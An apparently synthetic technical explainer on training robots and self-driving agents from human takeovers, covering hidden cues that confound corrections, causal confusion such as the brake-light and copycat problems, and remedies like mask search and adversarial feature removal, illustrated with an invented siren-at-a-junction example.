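# Learning from human overseers who act on information the agent cannot observe

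## What a takeover record contains and what it leaves out

Learning from human oversight is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the overseer, watches an automated agent at work and corrects it when it goes wrong. A training algorithm then uses the corrections to improve the agent, which may be a robot arm, a car or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. A takeover is a correction in which the overseer takes control from the agent. Other corrections include refusals, edits and corrective labels. Robotics papers mostly call a takeover an "intervention", a word that has a stricter meaning in causal inference.

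Overseers act on everything they perceive and know, including much that the agent cannot observe. A hidden cue is information that influences the overseer but is absent from the agent's observations. When a hidden cue leads to a correction, the training data contains the correction but not its cause.

Suppose a self-driving car is being tested in a city with a safety driver at the wheel. The car has cameras but no microphone. It approaches a junction on a green light, the road ahead is empty, and the software keeps the car at the same speed. The driver hears a siren from the side street and brakes. A few seconds later an ambulance crosses.

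### The mixed control log

A mixed control log is a record of one task in which the agent chose some of the actions and a human chose the others. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from such logs. Their system writes a row every 0.2 seconds, with five entries. For the siren scene the row would look like this:

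| Entry | Symbol | Siren scene |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's observation | o | Green light, empty junction, current speed |
| Agent's action | a_agent | Hold speed |
| Takeover flag | T | 1 |
| Human's action | a_human | Brake hard |
| Next observation | o′ | Same view, lower speed |

The takeover record does not include the siren. Later rows may show the ambulance, so an engineer who reviews the drive can sometimes work out what happened. But the software has to act on the earlier frames, and sometimes the ambulance turns onto another road before it comes into view.

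When the overseer does nothing, the entry for the human's action is empty, so the log doesn't show what the human would have done. When the overseer does take over, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the car had kept going. The log also includes the robot's action, which the overseer may not have seen before deciding whether to take over. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) assumes that the human makes this decision before seeing the action, based on a guess about what the robot will do.

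Takeover records differ in which actions they keep and how often they log them. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, keep both the robot's proposed action and the human's correction. They point out that an earlier system overwrites the proposal with the correction, so no one can tell how far the human moved the action. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that logs human-controlled stretches at a higher frequency than autonomous ones, so counting rows overstates the share of time the human was in control.

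### How training uses takeovers

A policy π gives the probability π(a | o) that an agent takes each possible action a when it receives observation o. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the human's action from the agent's observation. On a takeover row, the loss is −log π(a_human | o), which falls as the policy gives the human's action a higher probability. Peng and colleagues apply this loss to takeover rows only. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a simulated car, mixes the takeover data into the original driving demonstrations and retrains the policy over several rounds.

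A takeover also suggests that the agent was about to do something wrong, and most recent systems use that as well. Peng and colleagues train a second network to score actions, with a target of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the action it overrode. Liu and colleagues follow their imitation stage with preference training, which pushes the policy towards the expert's action and away from its own. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where the agent would have gone over the next few steps and record the same preference for the human's action over the agent's at each predicted state. One press of the brake then counts against holding speed at several points along the road. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the further ahead they project, the more likely it is that the human would no longer have chosen that action, and their bound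 on the policy's error contains a term for such mislabelled states.

Takeovers also serve as replay data. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent through trial, error and reward, keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL, which puts every step in one buffer and copies the human-controlled steps into another that also holds demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues use the same pair of buffers and draw half of each training batch from each. Peng and colleagues draw equally from two buffers that do not overlap, one for human steps and one for agent steps. If the human controls 5 per cent of the steps, each human step appears in training nineteen times as often as each agent step. A few takeovers with hidden causes can therefore affect training far more than their share of the recorded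 steps would suggest.

Korkmaz and Bıyık treat a stretch without a takeover as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough. Under that interpretation, the policy gets contradictory feedback on the same view from the siren drive and from a hundred quiet drives through the same junction.

### The assumption behind these methods

In all of these systems, the designers explain the correction in terms of what the agent can observe. Peng and colleagues write the takeover as a function I(s) and the human as a policy π(a | s), where s is the state. Cai and colleagues let the takeover depend on the agent's action too, as I(s, a). Korkmaz and Bıyık give the most detailed account of the overseer. In their model, the chance of a takeover rises with the gap between the value of the human's preferred action and the value the human expects from the robot, minus a penalty for the effort. All of that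 still depends only on s and a constant. In the theory, s is the state of the world, but in Peng and colleagues' algorithm it is the observation that the robot receives. Replacing the state with the observation is harmless only if the sensors capture everything the overseer reacts to.

Zhao and colleagues' system can misjudge the human when the takeover record leaves out something the human observed. The system predicts the human's correction from the state and the robot's proposal, along with a variance for each dimension of the action, and it treats high variance as a sign that the human is unreliable in that state. A driver might consistently brake for a siren ahead and pull over for a siren behind. If the record omits the sirens, it contains two different corrections for the same view. The model then estimates a high variance, and the system holds the policy less closely to the human's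 corrections in a situation where the human had better information.

Simulated overseers differ in whether they have information the agent lacks. Peng and colleagues replace the human in their simulations with a trained expert policy, which takes over whenever it gives the agent's action a probability below 0.05 in the same state. Because the expert and the agent see the same state, no takeover can depend on a hidden cue. Liu and colleagues' simulated expert reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, while the policy in training gets only camera images. The expert takes over when it foresees a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. A cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry could therefore trigger a takeover, and the policy would be trained as if the reason were visible in the images.

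For many robot tasks the assumption is probably close enough to true, since a camera pointed at a gripper and a socket shows most of what the operator cares about. Peng and colleagues' robots learned their tasks within 15 minutes, and Zhao and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.2 per cent over four manipulation tasks, against 57.5 per cent for the best competing method.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and collected about 200,000 steps. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions were nearly as good when people took over as when they did not. People instead stepped in after the robot had stalled for a while. The stall is recorded across earlier rows of the log, but a policy that receives only the current frame has no access to it. So whether a cue is hidden depends on which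 data the designers give the agent, as well as on its sensors.

In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) tried to predict corrections on a real robot from its camera features, joint positions and planned action. Their predictor anticipated 17 of 36 corrections in marker-insertion runs held out of its training data. With a network trained to copy the size and direction of the corrections, the robot succeeded in 11 of 36 trials across three tasks, compared with 12 of 36 without corrections. The paper's own method, which uses corrections to decide when and in which directions to experiment and task reward to make the final choice, succeeded in 27 of 36. These results show that much of a correction can remain unexplained in an ordinary laboratory task, though they don't prove that the operator used hidden cues, since the predictor had only eight to ten rollouts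 per task to learn from and operators vary.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes earlier work on corrections that the robot's model cannot represent. In that work, the robot weights each correction by how well its current hypothesis explains it. In the siren example, this would keep the policy from learning to brake at green lights, but it would also discard a correct and possibly life-saving action as if it were a mistake.

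### Causal diagrams and do(a)

In causal inference, a causal diagram can show what goes wrong, using one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The siren scene needs four nodes: the siren (together with its ambulance), the camera view, the braking, and the outcome (collision or no collision). Arrows run from the siren and the camera view to the braking, because the driver responds to both, and from all three to the outcome.

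*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) defines a path as a sequence of connected nodes, whichever way the arrows point. The path braking → outcome carries the effect of braking. The path braking ← siren → outcome also associates braking with the outcome in the data, but it carries no effect of braking. The siren is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome, so that their association differs from the action's effect.

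An analyst can block a path such as braking ← camera view → outcome by comparing only rows with the same camera view. Doing the same for the siren would require a siren column. A path where two arrows meet head to head, such as siren → braking ← camera view, is already blocked, but selecting rows by whether the driver braked opens it. Training on takeover rows alone makes that selection. If either a siren or a visible hazard is enough to make the driver brake, sirens will be common in the takeover rows with no visible hazard, even if sirens and hazards are unrelated on the road.

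The notation do(a) stands for a causal intervention, in which someone sets the action to a regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to show how intervening differs from observing. The reading on its pressure gauge is good evidence of the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge so that it points to zero does not change that pressure. Similarly, P(outcome | brake), the distribution of outcomes in rows where someone braked, can differ from P(outcome | do(brake)). In the log, hard braking at a green light occurs when an ambulance is nearby, so braking is associated with near misses even though it kept them from being worse.

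Letting a trained policy drive is a causal intervention too. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, write this intervention as do(π). The action now comes from the policy π, so the causal diagram no longer has an arrow from the siren to the braking. They prove that cloning reproduces the human's performance if the policy's inputs include everything that directly influenced the human's action and no unobserved variable influences both that action and another variable in the diagram. They note that the usual imitation methods assume the policy's inputs match the human's.

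### Three causes of a puzzling takeover

A takeover that makes no sense given the agent's observations does not necessarily involve a confounder. The driver may have been nervous. Or the agent may have observed the reason, but its learned policy may rely instead on another observed feature that accompanies the human's action without causing it. This error is called causal confusion.

| | Confounding | Noise | Causal confusion |
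|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A siren the car cannot detect | A driver on edge after a bad night | A pedestrian in view, while the policy relies on the dashboard brake light |
| Is the real cause in the agent's observation? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it affect the outcome other than through the action? | Yes | No | Usually |
| Effect of more data of the same kind | The bias stays | The scatter averages out | The error stays as long as the two features occur together |

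In the diagram, nervousness affects the outcome only through braking, so a comparison of outcomes with and without braking stays fair. The cloned policy will brake somewhat too often, at a rate that reflects how nervous the drivers are on average. But the diagram describes only a single moment. A driver who stays nervous for an hour brakes early at one junction and arrives slowly at the next. Nervousness then causes both the low speed and the braking there, and a learner may conclude that low speed is a reason to brake. Drivers may also be more nervous in rain, and rain does affect the outcome.

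Part of the literature uses "noise" in another sense. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In its airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data, while fluctuating operating costs shift the final price without the experts' knowledge. Such disturbances affect later states as well as actions. The example of a single nervous press of the brake pedal, made for no lasting reason, was not meant to represent them.

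Shao and colleagues note that work on causal confusion tacitly assumes that nothing relevant is hidden. But one drive can involve both causal confusion and hidden information. Suppose the siren sounds mostly near a hospital, and a hospital sign is visible from the junction. Because the siren is hidden from the cloned policy and the sign happens to accompany it, the policy may learn to brake for the sign.

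## How a hidden cue biases what the agent learns

Some invented numbers for the siren scene show how large these errors can get. The car's software proceeds at every green light. A siren is audible in 10 per cent of approaches to the junction. The overseer stops the car in 90 per cent of those approaches and in 5 per cent of the others, since people miss some sirens and sometimes brake for nothing. Proceeding despite a siren causes a collision half the time, and proceeding without one never does. In 1,000 approaches this gives:

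| | Overseer stops the car | Car proceeds | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren (100 approaches) | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| No siren (900 approaches) | 45 | 855 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 5 |

The overseer takes over in 135 of the 1,000 approaches, and 90 of these takeovers involve a siren. The software handles the other 865 approaches alone and collides in 5 of them, a rate of about 0.58 per cent. Without an overseer, the car would proceed in all 100 siren approaches and collide in 50 of them, which is 5 per cent of all approaches. Estimating the software's collision risk only from the approaches it handled alone therefore understates that risk by a factor of nearly nine.

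### What a clone learns

The camera view is the same in all 1,000 approaches. Suppose an engineer clones the behaviour in the log and treats each approach without a takeover as a decision to proceed. The clone can learn only one probability of stopping for this view, and its loss is lowest at 13.5 per cent. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result, which they call policy averaging. If u is the hidden cue and the clone is flexible enough, then

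π_clone(a | o) = E[π_human(a | o, u) | o]

The clone learns the human's policy averaged over the values of u that occur with observation o. For stopping at the junction, this average is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135.

This clone stops as often as the overseer, but its stops are unrelated to sirens. It collides in 0.10 × 0.865 × 0.5 = 4.3 per cent of approaches, compared with 0.5 per cent when the overseer is present. It stops needlessly in 0.90 × 0.135 = 12.2 per cent, compared with the overseer's 4.5 per cent.

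If the clone always takes its most probable action instead of sampling, it never stops, and its collision rate goes back to 5 per cent. Yet it agrees with the logged decision in 86.5 per cent of approaches, while the clone that stops at random agrees in only 76.6 per cent. An engineer who chose between them by agreement with the log would therefore pick the one that never stops for a siren. No policy based on this view alone can agree in more than 86.5 per cent of approaches. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling for a program that copies a better-informed teacher. There, the ceiling depends on how ambiguous the student's observations are, and a better network or optimiser cannot raise it.

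Cloning only the takeover rows, as Peng and colleagues do, produces the opposite policy. Every takeover row for this view contains a stop, so the clone learns to stop at every green light unless another part of the training counteracts this.

A clone of a well-informed human can do worse than a simple rule that ignores the human. If each stop carries a penalty of 1 and each collision a penalty of 100, which is far too low for a real collision but keeps the sums simple, the randomly stopping clone averages a penalty of 4.46 per approach. A car that stopped every time would average 1. Weihs and colleagues give another example, one version of which has four doors. The first door earns 1 point but needs a code that the student must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door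 that earns 2 points. The clone opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 point.

Language models that learn from a better-informed teacher end up with the same kind of average. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher can read a reference solution and the student cannot. The best possible student matches the teacher's behaviour averaged over the possible references, and updating the student cannot remove the loss that remains. *RAIL* (2026) changes the teacher instead, training it to act only on information that the student can also recover. This is reasonable for a teacher in a simulator, but it would require a safety driver to ignore sirens that the agent cannot hear.

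### A roadside sign takes the blame

The hospital sign is visible in 60 per cent of siren approaches and 20 per cent of the others, and it does not affect the overseer or collisions. In 1,000 approaches, the car passes the sign 240 times, 60 of them with a siren. The overseer stops the car in 54 of those 60 and in 9 of the other 180, so the takeover rate with the sign is 63 in 240, or 26 per cent. Without the sign, it is 72 in 760, or 9.5 per cent.

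A clone that receives the sign as an input learns these two rates. From its data, the sign appears to make a stop almost three times as likely. As long as the sign and the siren stay correlated, using the sign helps a little, so a test on further drives through the same streets would not reveal the mistake. The table shows what happens to this clone when only the signs change.

| Clone that uses the sign | Collisions | Needless stops |
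|---|---|---|
| Signs as in the training data | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Same number of signs, placed without regard to sirens | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| A sign at every junction | 3.7% | 23.6% |
| No signs | 4.5% | 8.5% |

When the signs no longer correlate with sirens, the clone does no better than one that ignores the signs. When every junction has a sign, needless stops double. Collisions fall slightly, but only because the clone stops more often, since it still can't tell which approaches are dangerous. The overseer's results would be 0.5 and 4.5 per cent in every row.

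### Estimating the risk of proceeding

Instead of copying the overseer, a learner can estimate the outcome of each action and choose the best one. Let Y be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In the log, the expected value E[Y | proceed, o] is 0.58 per cent. If the car proceeds whatever the overseer would have done, it is E[Y | do(proceed), o], or 5 per cent. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, show where the difference comes from. When the hidden cue can take a few distinct values, the two quantities are

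E[Y | a, o] = Σ_u E[Y | a, o, u] P(u | a, o)

E[Y | do(a), o] = Σ_u E[Y | a, o, u] P(u | o)

The two quantities differ only in their weights. A siren is present in 10 per cent of all approaches but in only 1.2 per cent of those in which the car proceeded, because the overseer prevented the car from proceeding in most approaches with a siren. Halving each share gives 5 and 0.58 per cent. Liao and colleagues add that the second quantity generally cannot be computed from the observed variables without more assumptions or information.

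The error can change the decision. With the costs above, proceeding appears to cost 0.58 per approach, although its true cost is 5. Stopping costs 1, so the learner proceeds.

The error can also make a policy look worse than it is. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) gives a toy problem with an observed variable S, a hidden variable U and an action A, each 0 or 1. S and U take each value with equal probability, and the reward is 8(A − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3). The best policy that uses only S earns 0.4 on average. The logged averages would put its value at 1.0 if the people whose actions were logged always chose A equal to U, and at −0.2 if they always chose the opposite. In both cases the averages still rank the actions correctly for each value of S, so a learner would find the right policy, but anyone deciding whether to deploy it would have the wrong estimate of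 its value.

More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. After 10,000 approaches in which the car proceeded, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the collision rate would run from about 0.43 to 0.73 per cent. After a million, it would run from 0.56 to 0.59 per cent, still far below 5 per cent.

Statisticians often correct for uneven selection by reweighting, which divides each row's contribution by its propensity, the probability of the logged action, so that rare choices count for more. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the nominal propensity, which analysts can estimate from observed variables, from the true propensity, which also depends on hidden ones. At the junction, the nominal propensity of proceeding is 0.865 in every row, so reweighting by it gives 0.005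 / 0.865, which is 0.58 per cent again.

The true propensity of proceeding is 0.95 without a siren and 0.10 with one. Each siren approach in which the car proceeded therefore counts ten times, so the 5 collisions become 50 in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 5 per cent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding* that weighting by the true propensity gives an unbiased estimate even with hidden confounders, but weighting by the nominal propensity does not guarantee this. Including the sign in the nominal propensity raises the estimate only from 0.58 to 0.63 per cent. A visible feature can therefore be associated with the hidden cue strongly enough to mislead a clone but still barely help to correct the estimate.

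### Takeovers as penalties

Some methods treat the takeover itself as a penalty. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The agent then learns to avoid takeovers, even if the human's own driving is poor. In their experiments, average performance was two to three times that of the best variants of an established imitation method. They assume that the overseer is more likely to take over when the agent does something bad.

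The invented overseer satisfies this assumption, since takeovers are eighteen times as likely when proceeding is dangerous. But the agent can't hear the siren, so the average penalty for proceeding is 0.135 whether or not there is one. If the agent could hear, the average would be 0.9 with a siren and 0.05 without. The penalty is therefore 2.7 times too large at green lights that look the same but have no siren, and less than a sixth of what it should be when there is a siren.

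What the agent does next depends on how overseers respond when it stops. If they never take over from a stationary car, stopping has no penalty and the agent stops at every green light. Suppose instead that they make the stopped car proceed in a share x of the approaches without a siren, and never intervene when there is one. The average penalty for stopping is then 0.9x. Once x exceeds 15 per cent, this is larger than the average penalty of 0.135 for proceeding, so the agent proceeds at every green light, even when there is a siren. In both cases, the agent fails to learn what the overseers were trying to teach, which is to stop at a green light only when there is a siren.

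In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) penalise a longer stretch of driving before each takeover, because overseers often react late. They train a cost function on pairs of driving segments, so that it tends to assign a higher cost to a segment that leads to a takeover than to one that doesn't. They warn that some actions in the longer stretch may have been safe. To reduce the risk of penalising those actions, they ask overseers roughly how late they reacted. A siren creates a different problem, because the overseer may have reacted immediately to a sound that isn't in the record.

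In their comparison formula, the probability that segment i costs more than segment j is e^(c_i) / (e^(c_i) + e^(c_j)), where c is a segment's total cost. If the two segments look identical, their costs are equal and the probability is one half, however the cost function is trained. Training can therefore improve predictions only for pairs that look different. In some pairs from the invented log, only one approach ended in a takeover and only one had the sign. The takeover happened at the sign in 77 per cent of these pairs. Training on these comparisons alone would give the sign an extra cost of about 1.2, even though the sign has never caused a takeover.

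### Errors over several steps

Most reinforcement learning estimates long-term value by working backwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of what comes next, usually multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1:

Q(o, a) = E[r + γV(o′) | o, a]

Here r is the reward and V(o′) is the estimated value of the next observation. A penalty at the junction therefore lowers the estimated value of the road leading up to it. With five steps a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the average penalty of 0.135 lowers the estimated value two seconds earlier by 0.122.

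Teegavarapu and colleagues faced the opposite case, because their method adds a reward bonus to takeover steps. With a single value estimate, the bonus would spread backwards and reinforce the actions that led to the takeover, so they keep two. One learns from the task reward alone and supplies all the future values. The other adds the bonus, which therefore stays at the takeover step. The same separation should stop a penalty from spreading back along the road, but the penalty would still affect a quiet junction that looks like the one with the siren.

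Biased outcome estimates also affect earlier choices. Suppose the car can avoid the junction by taking a side road that costs 0.8 in extra time. The learner believes the junction costs 0.58, so it stays on the main road and then proceeds through the green light at a true cost of 5. With correct figures it would take the side road, because its best option at the junction is to stop, which costs 1. The error also grows over a journey. If sirens occur independently at each junction, an unsupervised drive that would cross ten such junctions has a 40 per cent chance of a collision, but the rate in the log gives 5.6 per cent.

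A hidden cue can bias the learner's estimates of which state comes next, as well as its estimates of reward. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that how often one state follows another in a log equals the true transition probability only if nothing hidden influences both the action and the next state. The paper finds that the values learned by CQL, a widely used algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, do not account for such confounding.

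Removing the bias would correct the car's estimate to 5 per cent, but the car still could not hear. It could choose sensibly between always stopping and always proceeding, but no policy based on the camera view could match the overseer. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows this in a simulated clinic where a physician decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and economic circumstances influence the physician's decision, the patient's health and the hormone level at the next visit. An agent given an exact model of the simulation, but unable to observe mood or circumstances, did no better than one choosing treatments at random.

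## How a correction gets blamed on the wrong visible feature

The hospital sign misled the clone because the siren was missing from its data. A clone can make the same kind of mistake even when the real cause is visible to the camera. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians, but the light is on in almost every recorded frame where the driver is braking, so a clone can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, this clone brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the clone brakes. If engineers cover the dashboard and retrain the same network, it has to use the pedestrian and drives well.

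The light is misleading because each observation depends partly on what the driver did a moment earlier. Braking turns on the indicator light and lowers the speed, and the driver is usually still braking when the next frame arrives. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the previous state and action to every part of the current observation. Only some of those parts influence the driver's next action, but all of them can correlate with it. The correlation holds while the human drives, but once the clone drives, its own actions control the light, which then carries no information about what the human would have done.

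Held-out error, the error on recordings kept back from training, does not reveal this fault. The same human made those recordings, so the light predicts braking just as well in them.

### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games by giving policies more information than they needed. One version of each task included the expert's previous action in the observation, as an extra number at an unknown position among the inputs in the control tasks and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. The other version replaced the number with random noise in the control tasks and used the original screen in the games.

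The policies that received the previous action as input and those that did not used the same network and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out data. With more demonstrations, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's score. The policies with it needed many more demonstrations to get there, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had lower held-out error but scored worse when it played.

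De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier study by Wang and others, who trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without it.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| "Interventions" | 2.94 | 1.30 |
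| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. The spreads are wide (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions with history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without), and the reproduced table gives no unit for distance. Perplexity over a set of discrete choices cannot fall below 1, so the perplexity row may hold a related measure. The figures are consistent with causal confusion, but they don't show which feature the policy relied on.

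### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many such failures to the policy's reliance on the previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action matches the driver except when the light changes, but if it drives the car itself, it never moves off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the human's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can work out the last action from its observations, often from just two successive frames.

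To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and the clones' actions were easier to predict on all six simulated robots they tried. On Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The clones whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward, although six robots are few for a correlation. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

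Even so, a policy often needs past observations. Wen and colleagues' robots could observe their joint positions but not their joint speeds, and in five of the six tasks a clone given two frames scored higher than a clone given one.

### Traces of the takeover itself

A mixed control log can contain other misleading features, because taking control changes what the sensors record. The car may jolt or slow down at the handover, or a dashboard icon may light up to show that a human is driving. If someone corrects a robot arm by hand, the hand stays in the camera image throughout. These examples are hypothetical, but the reasoning is the same as for the brake light. The jolt, the icon and the hand accompany most of the human's recorded actions, but they cannot have caused the overseer's decision to act because they appear after it.

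The invented junction shows how well such a feature can predict braking. Suppose each of the 1,000 approaches fills 50 rows, and the driver brakes for the last 30 rows of the 135 approaches with a takeover. The icon lights up one row after the takeover begins. A clone that never brakes is wrong on 4,050 of the 50,000 rows, or 8.1 per cent. A clone that brakes whenever the icon is lit is wrong only on the first row of each takeover, or 0.27 per cent of all rows. Without an overseer the icon never lights, so both clones drive through every green light and collide in 5 per cent of approaches.

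The danger depends on which rows the algorithm imitates. If it imitates only takeover rows, the icon is lit in nearly all of them and can hardly help predict the action. The policy will then drive with the icon off, a condition almost absent from its training data. If the algorithm also imitates the agent's own rows, the icon separates braking from proceeding almost perfectly.

Engineers can crop an icon out of the image or train only on frames from before the handover. Speed is harder to deal with, because the takeover itself may cause a drop in speed, but the policy still needs the car's speed as an input.

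### Searching for the right mask

De Haan and colleagues' remedy tries to find out which features the policy should use. A mask G is a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature, where a zero hides the feature. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks, so 20 features would already give more than a million. Rather than train a policy for each, they train a single network:

π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G])

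Here x is the list of features, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its mask value, zero or one. The training algorithm draws masks at random, so the network learns to predict the human's action from any subset of the features. The network also receives the mask, which lets it distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.

Masks that keep the brake light predict the demonstrations well, so the demonstrations cannot show which mask is right. The second stage therefore gathers new evidence in one of two ways.

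- **Expert queries.** The policy runs under a mixture of masks and collects the states it reaches. The algorithm picks the states where different masks disagree most about what to do and asks the expert for the right action. It then favours the masks that predict the expert's answers. For the car, a useful query would show a pedestrian with the brake light off.
- **Returns.** The policy runs whole episodes under sampled masks, and the algorithm records the total reward of each. Masks similar to the successful ones become more likely in later episodes.

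In both cases a linear regression gives each feature a weight, which sets the probability that the next mask will include it. The algorithm can therefore learn about a feature without trying every combination of features. At the end it keeps the most probable mask.

Using returns, the search found the correct mask on MountainCar and Hopper and earned nearly as much reward as the policies without the previous action after tens of episodes. For the games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then matched a policy trained on compressed screens without the symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and improved on the confused policy in Enduro.

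Expert queries closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper. They required far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels states the learner visits. DAgger took tens of thousands of queries to reach a similar reward on Hopper. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

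The method also depends on separating the features. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's inputs, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Searching by returns would also be dangerous on a real road, because it means driving with candidate masks, some of which hide pedestrians.

### Removing a feature without a search

Wen and colleagues already know which feature they want to suppress, the previous action, so they don't need to search for it. They train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and they train the policy to make this difficult. Erasing everything about the previous action would also erase much of what predicts the next one, since the two are usually similar. They therefore give the adversary the next action as well, so that training doesn't push the policy to discard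 information the two actions share.

Together with a penalty on the amount of information in the representation, this raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. On a walking robot, the reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On the humanoid robot, it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. The Hopper results also show that error on held-out demonstrations can be a misleading guide to reward. Without the information penalty, the adversarial policy had about ten times the plain clone's error on those demonstrations but earned more than twice the clone's reward. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet on tasks with images.

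Dropout, which hides parts of the input at random during training, is simpler. When Wen and colleagues applied it to past observations, it did worse than plain cloning on five of the six robots. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, dropout over individual features helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than the mask search did. Among the Atari games, it helped only on UpNDown.

Object-level dropout hides whole objects during training, so the policy has to learn from several things in the scene. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that regularising policies to attend to multiple objects, as earlier work does, weakens a policy's attention to a misleading feature but does not eliminate it. The remaining attention is a problem in the brake light example, because the light would be fully visible again when the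 clone drives.

Pfrommer and colleagues' own method finds features to mask by choosing how each demonstration starts. Later in a demonstration, almost everything correlates with everything else because of shared history. At the first step there is no history, and the experimenters set the starting state at random. Their algorithm then tests each feature as follows:

1. Check whether any variable in the starting state, such as the position of a pole, is statistically related to the feature at the first step.
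2. Check whether the same variable is related to any of the expert's actions in the next few steps.
3. Mask the feature if no variable passes both checks.

For a car, the experimenters would vary the pedestrian's starting position. This position affects both the image of the pedestrian and the driver's braking, so the algorithm keeps that part of the image. The starting position does not affect whether the brake light is on in the first frame, so the light fails the first check.

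Under their assumptions, and with enough demonstrations, the algorithm almost never masks a feature that influences the expert, although it may keep some that don't. They tested it on balancing a pole and on reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, both with a coloured mark that showed the previous action. The masked policies did much better than policies cloned without masking. On the pole task they came close to a policy whose designers had covered the mark by hand, but on the arm a gap remained, probably because the learned features did not separate cleanly. The method needs no expert queries or rewards. But to use it on takeovers, engineers would have to start drives just before a hazard, since the algorithm examines only the reactions that follow the starting state.

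### Feedback as a rival explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures are not really about causality. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but the learner in their experiments observes every relevant variable, so cloning would recover the human's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network.

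The brake-light example supports them. In the first frame of each stop, the pedestrian is in view, the light is still off, and the driver brakes. A clone that fitted those frames would brake for a pedestrian even when the light is off. But these frames are rare, so a network with limited data or capacity can get them wrong with little effect on its average error.

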